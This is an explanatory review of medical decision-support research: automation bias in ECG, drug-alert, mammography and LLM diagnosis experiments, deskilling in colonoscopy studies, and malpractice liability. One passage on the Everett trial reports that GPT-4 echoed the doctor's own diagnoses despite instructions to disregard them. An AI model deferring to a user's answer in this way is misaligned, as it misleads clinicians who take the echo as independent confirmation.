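Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the slightly lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

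Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis).

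MASAI's AI also did more than advise. It scored each mammogram for risk, and the score decided whether one radiologist or two would read it. On Liu and Liu's scale, marking a suspicious area is advice (A1), but assigning readers without case-by-case approval is closer to bounded delegated action (A3). The reduction in work came largely from assigning readers this way, since most mammograms no longer had two. The trial supports the combined system, but it can't show how many extra cancers radiologists would have found if the AI had only marked the images.

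## When do people follow wrong advice?

Software that helps doctors on average can still mislead them about particular patients. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of automation bias: commission errors (following wrong advice, such as cancelling a safe drug because of a false alert) and omission errors (missing a problem that the system did not flag).

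Hospital logs are a poor way to study either error. They record whether a doctor accepted an alert but not whether the alert was right, and they contain nothing about dangers the software missed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice and see how they respond.

### Heart tracings and faulty alerts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a computer often adds a diagnosis to the tracing. *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009) reports an experiment in which 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) read a short case description and an ECG, then chose a treatment. Some also received a false computer reading of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), while the rest received no computer reading. Of the residents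 who got the false reading, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

The false reading had no measurable effect on how residents interpreted the tracing, but it did affect what they recommended. Among residents who saw ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure when the computer reading matched theirs, compared with 25% when they had no computer reading. The matching reading may have made them more willing to act. A study that checked only doctors' diagnoses would miss this harm. However, all the residents saw the same tracing, so the effect could be quite different with another one.

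Doctors also miss computer errors in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined ECGs from primary care in one Swedish region. The software diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs to prevent clotting. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

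Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of error with drug alerts. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient came with a list of three or eight drugs, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. Three patients had correct alerts, three had no alerts, and three had an alert for a safe drug but none for the dangerous one.

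| Alerts | Students who missed the dangerous drug | Students who left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Most still followed the false alert, and they missed dangerous drugs more often than when they had no software.

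The experiment can't show how much harm the missing alerts did by themselves. Every faulty scenario also included a false alert, and a student who had just removed a drug may have assumed the problem was fixed and stopped looking. Experienced prescribers might also do better than the students, few of whom had trained on an electronic prescribing system.

### Missed cancers and false marks

Lyell and colleagues also cite early studies of computer-aided mammography, in which readers missed cancers that the software had failed to mark. Research on current systems has found that readers have much the same problem and also strongly tend to follow the software's wrong ratings.

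*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
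|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, beginners did almost as well as the most experienced radiologists. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff mostly on cases the AI gets right could therefore conclude that it no longer needs experienced radiologists.

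The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would have rated wrongly without help. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 suggestions is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. It is hard to say whether the high error rate led the radiologists to follow wrong advice more or less often. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so rarer ones might be even harder to catch.

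Very experienced readers can sometimes resist wrong advice completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

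*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study of omission errors among ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored them. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

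The readers did better with AI on the 14 normal mammograms where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing a median of 39%, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on the study, shows one of these images. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did when the AI marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

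On the missed cancers, the readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without, which is about one fixation fewer in a 25-second reading. This difference seems too small to explain why they found so many fewer cancers. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier research in which people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

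This was a small pilot study, and the round with AI always came second. By then the readers may have become less inclined to call women back for more tests, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more normal mammograms. The researchers had also deliberately included many mammograms that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and readers in ordinary screening would face such mistakes much less often.

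Software can improve readers' overall sensitivity even if it makes them much worse at finding the cancers it misses. Suppose that it marks 90% of cancers and that readers' sensitivity on the other 10% falls by 32 percentage points, as it did here. This lowers sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points. Overall sensitivity still rises if the software raises sensitivity on the marked cancers by more than about 3.6 points. Sánchez reports that sensitivity in the MASAI screening trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, so the AI's benefits there outweighed any harm from its omissions.

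### Doctors trained to expect errors

Warning doctors that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

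Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, and the doctors faced wrong advice in half of their cases, far more often than they would expect from a good model.

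NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, although they were free to ignore it. Advice that doctors request therefore carries some of the same risk as advice that appears automatically.

### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Doctors may follow wrong advice as readily when they think it comes from a colleague as when they think it comes from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

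Radiologists diagnosed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. A survey of what doctors think of an AI system may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will use it.

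This suggests that automation bias is at least partly a general weakness in how people take advice. But every group in the experiment received advice, so the results can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused.

Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as especially susceptible to wrong advice, but their results are weak evidence of consistent differences between radiologists. Each radiologist saw only two cases with wrong advice, and 27.5% got both wrong while 28.3% got both right. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case wrong, about 25% would get both wrong and about 25% would get both right, which is close to what the study found.

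### Why doctors dismiss alerts but follow suggestions

Doctors override about four in five drug interaction alerts but follow a lot of wrong advice elsewhere, perhaps partly because they respond to a system's general reliability instead of judging each piece of advice. When most alerts are wrong, a doctor who dismisses all of them is usually right. The Swedish ECG software was right for 91% of the patients it flagged, so a doctor who accepted all of those diagnoses would be right equally often. Both habits are reasonable if checking is impractical, but neither adds any human judgement (*g* equals *b*).

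If this is right, hospitals that remove false alerts may find that doctors question the remaining ones less. The students in Lyell's experiment, who had been told that the alerts were highly accurate, went against correct ones in only 8.3% of scenarios. Practising doctors override alerts far more often, even though the alert in the experiment looked much like a real one and offered the same choice between removing the drug and giving a reason. The format of an alert therefore can't fully explain why doctors dismiss it.

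People don't need to see a good track record before they trust advice, however. Gaube's doctors had no previous experience with their adviser, yet the radiologists among them still answered incorrectly in about half of the cases where the advice was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but every participant received them, so we can't tell from their experiment how much this early success mattered.

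Timing may matter too. A drug alert usually asks a doctor to reverse a decision, whereas a suggested diagnosis often arrives before the doctor has made one. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors normally ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, but in their experiment the advice came with the X-ray. Lyell's students had not chosen the drugs on their list either, so removing one did not mean admitting a mistake. This could be another reason they accepted so many alerts.

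People may also follow wrong advice when it is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that people use AI well when they can easily check its output, as with a marked spot on an image, and badly when checking takes as much reasoning as solving the problem. The eye-tracking study fits this idea, since readers could check a false mark by looking at one place but had to search the whole image to find a cancer the AI had missed. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was also especially harmful on two X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that doctors often overlook.

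But Lyell's students could check an alert in seconds, and most still followed the false ones. They were no more likely to follow a false alert when the researchers interrupted them or had them prescribe eight drugs instead of three. Knowledge also affects how hard checking is. All the readers in the aneurysm study could look at the spot the AI had marked, but only the very experienced ones called the scans unremarkable as often as they had without AI.

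### Explanations and warning lights

Designers often hope that doctors will catch more errors if the software explains its advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple explanation, a mark on the X-ray showing where the suggested problem was. The mark improved the accuracy of doctors from internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

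All the advice in that experiment was correct, so the results show only that explanations can make people more willing or able to use good advice. Explanations might do the same for bad advice. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on advice even when it was wrong. Sánchez adds that common methods of explaining an AI's output construct the explanation afterwards, without reproducing how the model reached its answer, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same output. A doctor could find such an explanation convincing without being any better able to judge the advice.

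Showing doctors how far to trust each answer may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

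This is direct evidence that a design change can help when advice is wrong. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them worked. The light is also advice from software. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors trust that answer even more.

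### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the software's. This should make them less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion, but it could also make them more likely to keep a wrong answer of their own. *Medical Education* (2011), an article on computers in medical training, describes a study of residents who used the diagnostic program QMR. They tended to stick to the diagnosis they already had, although they said they might reconsider if it was missing from QMR's top ten.

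*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. In the trial, 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down its own answers, pasted them into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, although the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

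Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether answering before seeing that advice protects doctors when it is wrong. When most of the advice is good, a method that makes doctors more independent may lower their scores, even if it helps them when the AI is wrong.

When the doctor answered first, the AI also tended to copy the doctor, a problem the older systems did not have. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to disregard it. A doctor who sees a mistaken diagnosis repeated back may take this as confirmation. The obvious solution is to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and to keep its analysis hidden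 until the doctor has committed to an answer.

If a hospital records the doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice, it can also see what the advice changed. In Everett's trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. If doctors see the advice from the start, nobody can count how often it led them to abandon a correct answer.

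## Does relying on advice weaken skill?

Recording a doctor's answer before showing the software's advice also reveals how well the doctor works alone. Relying on software could leave doctors performing worse on their own than they should, but studies often treat several different outcomes as one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients alone and 80 with a computer's help. If the hospital switches the computer off and the doctor drops back to 70, the doctor has lost the computer's help but no skill. A drop to 60 would be deskilling. A trainee might start at 40 and reach 60 while working with the computer, when ordinary training would have led to 70. A before-and-after study would show an improvement of 20, even though the trainee never acquired part of the skill. Detecting that shortfall would require a comparison with similar trainees who had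 no computer.

### The Leeds abdominal pain program

Around 1970, Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, explains that they chose this problem because it is common, a handful of diseases cause most cases, and an operation usually shows whether the diagnosis was right.

The program considered seven diagnoses, including "non-specific" pain that needs no surgery. For each one it applied Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a disease in light of what the doctor has found:

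P(disease given findings) is proportional to P(disease) × P(finding 1 given disease) × P(finding 2 given disease) × …

The program then scaled the seven results to add up to 100%. Multiplying the terms assumes the findings are independent among patients with the same disease, which is a simplification.

In the team's first large test, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pain has moved to the lower right in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain, and that the abdomen is tense in 70% and 20% respectively. For a patient with both findings, multiplying the three rates for each diagnosis gives 0.28 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.118 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.015 for non-specific pain. If these were the only two possible diagnoses, the chance of appendicitis would be 0.118 / (0.118 + 0.015),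 or 89%.

The real probabilities came from patients' records. When the team used clinicians' own estimates instead, the program became significantly less accurate. They also checked whether different doctors would record the same findings, left out those that doctors interpreted very differently, and put the rest on a structured form for doctors to fill in.

The 1971 test covered 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary. The team entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient, and didn't show the surgeons the program's diagnosis. The program's leading diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right for 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. These clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, and the program made the same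 mistake in six.

In 1974 the Leeds team reported that doctors' own diagnoses had become more accurate during a trial of the program. Their accuracy fell back after the trial ended, so they lost that improvement rather than the skill they had before it. They apparently worked more carefully while someone was checking their diagnoses, but didn't keep the habit. The effect of McDonald's reminders in Indianapolis also disappeared soon after he withdrew them.

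### Was it the computer or the form?

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a later and much larger study, covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres in England. It compared a baseline period with a later period when doctors had the program. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% with the program. Part of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, since a blank counted as an error. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell by about half, as did the rate of unnecessary operations. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could be chance.

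The program was right in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, down from 91.8% in the first test. Its advice was only slightly better than the diagnoses junior doctors were now making, which raises the question of what else had changed.

At four of the centres, Adams and colleagues tested this by giving 112 doctors different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the structured form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. Doctors who also received feedback on their own performance averaged at least 68% at every hospital. So the form, which gave no advice, produced 11 of the 19 points gained before feedback was added. Hasman thinks it worked because doctors who used it collected more of the relevant information.

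Sutton went further in the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), arguing that the research suffered from poor design, bias and selective reporting, and that much of the benefit came from the forms and some from the feedback. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, while clinicians were right in 65%. One likely reason is that the program depended on local conditions. Hasman points out that family doctors send different mixes of patients to different hospitals, which changes how common each disease is, and that doctors at different hospitals use the same terms differently, which changes the other probabilities in the formula.

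Sutton was right that the form accounted for much of the improvement, but adding the computer to the form brought another eight points in the eight-centre study. In a comparison covering 12,506 patients at two hospitals, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) also found that doctors did better with forms and computer feedback than with forms alone.

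In the same comparison, doctors who had the form and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who got the computer's diagnosis on the spot. If that is right, teaching can provide much of the benefit of advice without relying on a system that could be switched off. But the comparison was between groups of doctors in different periods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

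None of the later Leeds studies tested for deskilling. The eight-centre study never took the system away after introducing it. One hospital reported gains that lasted about a decade, but it was still using the system, so its results don't show how well its doctors could diagnose alone. Few hospitals kept the program long enough to test for this. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987 and only two still used it routinely after a year. Getting an answer took about five minutes, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

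### The Polish colonoscopy study

The question came up again with software that doctors use for hours at a time. In 2026, Sánchez searched for direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling and found only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025).

As part of a trial, four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In their main analysis, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the new system. The 19 endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, had each done more than 2,000 and had almost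 28 years' experience on average.

Before they started using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The main problem is that the patients before and after the software was introduced were different. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the free capacity to take people off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it (with and without AI). The new patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger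 ones. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after exposure to AI. But the clinics had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases, so no adjustment could fully account for differences in why patients had one.

The procedures with AI switched on give a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of those patients. An earlier randomised trial had found that this product raises detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have been about 34% if the patients and the doctors' attention had stayed the same. Instead, it was lower than before the software arrived. Detection may have fallen both with and without AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less attentive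 and the software made up only some of the difference. The study's results don't show which explanation is correct.

Budzyń and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion from the same numbers that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. The doctors working without AI in a trial may also use it for other patients, and if using it has made them worse, AI will look more helpful than it is. In Poland, AI would appear to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the clinics' rate without it had been 28.4% a few months earlier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this conclusion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

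Zhou also notes that the clinics did not record withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. This matters because doctors who hurry find less. The extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors were not necessarily busier, but without withdrawal times nobody can check whether they hurried.

The fall also differed between male and female endoscopists. Detection fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 men, which could be chance, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them examined by the women. The women had started well above average, as had the clinics with the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop in the next period even if skill doesn't change. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this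 possibility for the clinics.

Even if the decline is real, three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would still count as deskilling, because patients examined without AI get worse care than before, but it might be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

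### Taking the software away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their study in advance and followed the same 13 Norwegian endoscopists as they performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the study. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

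The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. Its last row, calculated from the figures for individual doctors, covers the four less experienced doctors who did more than 80 procedures in the final phase.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
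| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 4 of those 7 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |

Among the seven less experienced doctors, detection rose with AI and then fell part of the way back without it. The four who stayed through the last phase ended almost where they began. The group's average kept over half of its gain, but the other three doctors, who had found fewer polyps from the start, did only 56 procedures between them in that phase. Their near absence would have raised the average even if nobody had improved. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues also found essentially no change between the first and last phases. As in Leeds, the gain lasted only while the doctors had help.

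The experienced doctors, who are the group to compare with the Polish doctors, showed no significant change in any phase. This is evidence against a large lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one, because the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also didn't help these six doctors find more polyps while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The six doctors may therefore have paid the software too little attention to become dependent on it.

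The findings of both studies could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade over time once the software is removed. The studies also counted different things. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook very small adenomas, only the Polish measure would detect this.

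### Three years in Japan

The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years while they worked both with and without AI. The researchers matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies so that the patients examined with and without AI were similar, and tracked each doctor's progress with a running total that rose or fell after every procedure. Detection without AI did not decline; it improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and stayed about the same among those who had started lower.

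The evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors is weaker than the editorial's word "robust" implies, because the study has no group that went without AI for the same three years. Three years of practice might have improved the better doctors anyway, so a small loss from using AI could be hidden inside a larger gain from experience. Some members of the team had also developed the software.

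The study prompted a dispute about what the doctors had found. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers than those working with it. They had found 31 cancers (a rate of 1.8%), compared with 16 (0.7%) with AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

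Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. They think the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching missed. This is plausible, and more convincing than the small numbers, since a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But it also weakens their own study, because patients with more disease may have tended to be examined without AI. Doctors would then have found more disease without AI for that reason, and their unassisted skill would look better preserved than it was.

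### Learning with the software on

Most of the evidence so far concerns doctors who learned to work without AI. All 19 endoscopists studied in Poland were experienced, although the editorial on the Japanese study wrongly describes the Polish decline as worst among the less experienced. The Japanese study had no beginners, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies.

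Orzeszko, Gach, Necka and colleagues (2025) reviewed trainees' records and found that using computer-aided detection in their initial training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. This suggests that the software can teach, as the Leeds teaching package did. It may do so by pointing out growths that a beginner would have missed, while they are still in view. But the study was retrospective, and trainees who start with new equipment may also have better teachers or better-run clinics.

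The Norwegian results are harder to interpret. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase on average 17 months after the first, and they had not clearly improved. AI may have held back their learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. We can't tell which without a comparison group of similar doctors who trained over the same months without AI.

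### A trial that could settle it

In their published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as generating a hypothesis and ask for rigorous trials. Mori also worked on the Norwegian study. In their original paper, they suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design suits treatments whose effects wear off, but it is risky here because any change AI makes to a doctor's skill may carry over into the period without it.

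A cleaner study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then switch it off for everyone and compare the two groups. The comparison group would control for seasons, suspended screening programmes and the effects of practice. Trainees would need their own trial with the same design, since that is the only way to detect skills they never acquired. Testing everyone again a few months later would show whether any loss lasted.

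Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unassisted colonoscopies per group, and detecting a fall half that size takes about 3,400 per group. The actual numbers needed would be higher because results from patients of the same doctor are not independent. The number of doctors therefore matters as much as the number of patients, and 13 or 19 doctors is a small sample.

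### Preserving skill

Researchers have proposed ways to protect doctors' skills faster than they have tested them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and to track each doctor's performance with and without AI separately. They argue that practising a task less once a tool does it reliably is not always bad, because doctors can turn their attention to something else, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that the camera easily misses, but that it becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the tool fails. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for AI-off sessions and structured assessments for trainees. They say that professional societies are already writing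 training guidelines, but with little evidence to base them on.

Neither letter cites a trial of practice with the AI turned off. The Polish study tested this by accident, and its result is discouraging. Its doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software was introduced, far more unassisted practice than a hospital that has bought the system is likely to schedule. If the decline was real, that practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI and did not decline, so the amount of practice may matter less than what doctors do with it. Feedback may help, since doctors in the eight-centre study of abdominal pain did best when they also received feedback on their own performance.

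Hospitals can't rely on doctors to notice when their own skills decline. Hasman describes a study of junior doctors in an emergency department who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, although fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

Separate audits are sensible, and some clinics already have most of what they need for them. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which doesn't use AI, monitors each endoscopist's detection rate and withdrawal times and helps those with low rates improve. A clinic that did this with AI always on would learn only how well the doctor and the software did together. Even with regular AI-off days, auditing one doctor would be a slow way to detect a problem. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in three months. At that rate, one doctor would take six years to do the 820 needed to detect a six-point fall reliably.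 A clinic could get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, or by having every doctor look for growths in the same recorded colonoscopies each year without AI.

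## Who is liable when advice is followed or ignored?

When software gives a doctor bad advice, the patient will usually sue the doctor. Courts have decided few cases about such advice, so most of the evidence comes from general malpractice law and from experiments with mock juries.

### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims allege negligence. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) lists four things a patient must prove under US law: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached that duty, the patient suffered harm, and the breach caused the harm.

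To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a prudent doctor would have done in the same situation. The law requires typical care, not superior care, so a decision can turn out badly without being negligent. Expert witnesses describe what is typical, and either side can cite clinical guidelines. Most patients who suffer a medical error never sue, and those who do win about 20% of the time.

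The standard of care changes as medicine does. If most doctors adopt a kind of software, a doctor who ignores it or uses it badly may fall below the standard. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024) points out that earlier decision support helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, and that refusing to adopt new tools could eventually count as harmful.

### Four cases

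A doctor's legal position depends on whether the advice was right and whether the doctor followed it.

| Advice | Doctor's response | Doctor's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Low, and the record of the advice may help the defence |
| Right | Rejected | High, because the patient can show that the doctor had a warning |
| Wrong | Followed | High if a prudent doctor would have noticed the mistake |
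| Wrong | Rejected | Low, unless the patient comes to harm anyway |

Suppose a doctor follows the warning about warfarin and prescribes a different antibiotic, and the patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to it. The patient was harmed, but a prudent doctor would have made the same choice.

Rejecting correct advice is more dangerous. CRICO's *Overriding drug alerts results in patient death*, a case report from a malpractice insurer, describes a junior cardiologist who overrode alerts about interactions between dofetilide, a heart rhythm drug, and three other drugs. The claim settled for more than $400,000. The doctor also hadn't checked the chart for all of the patient's medications, so the override wasn't the only problem.

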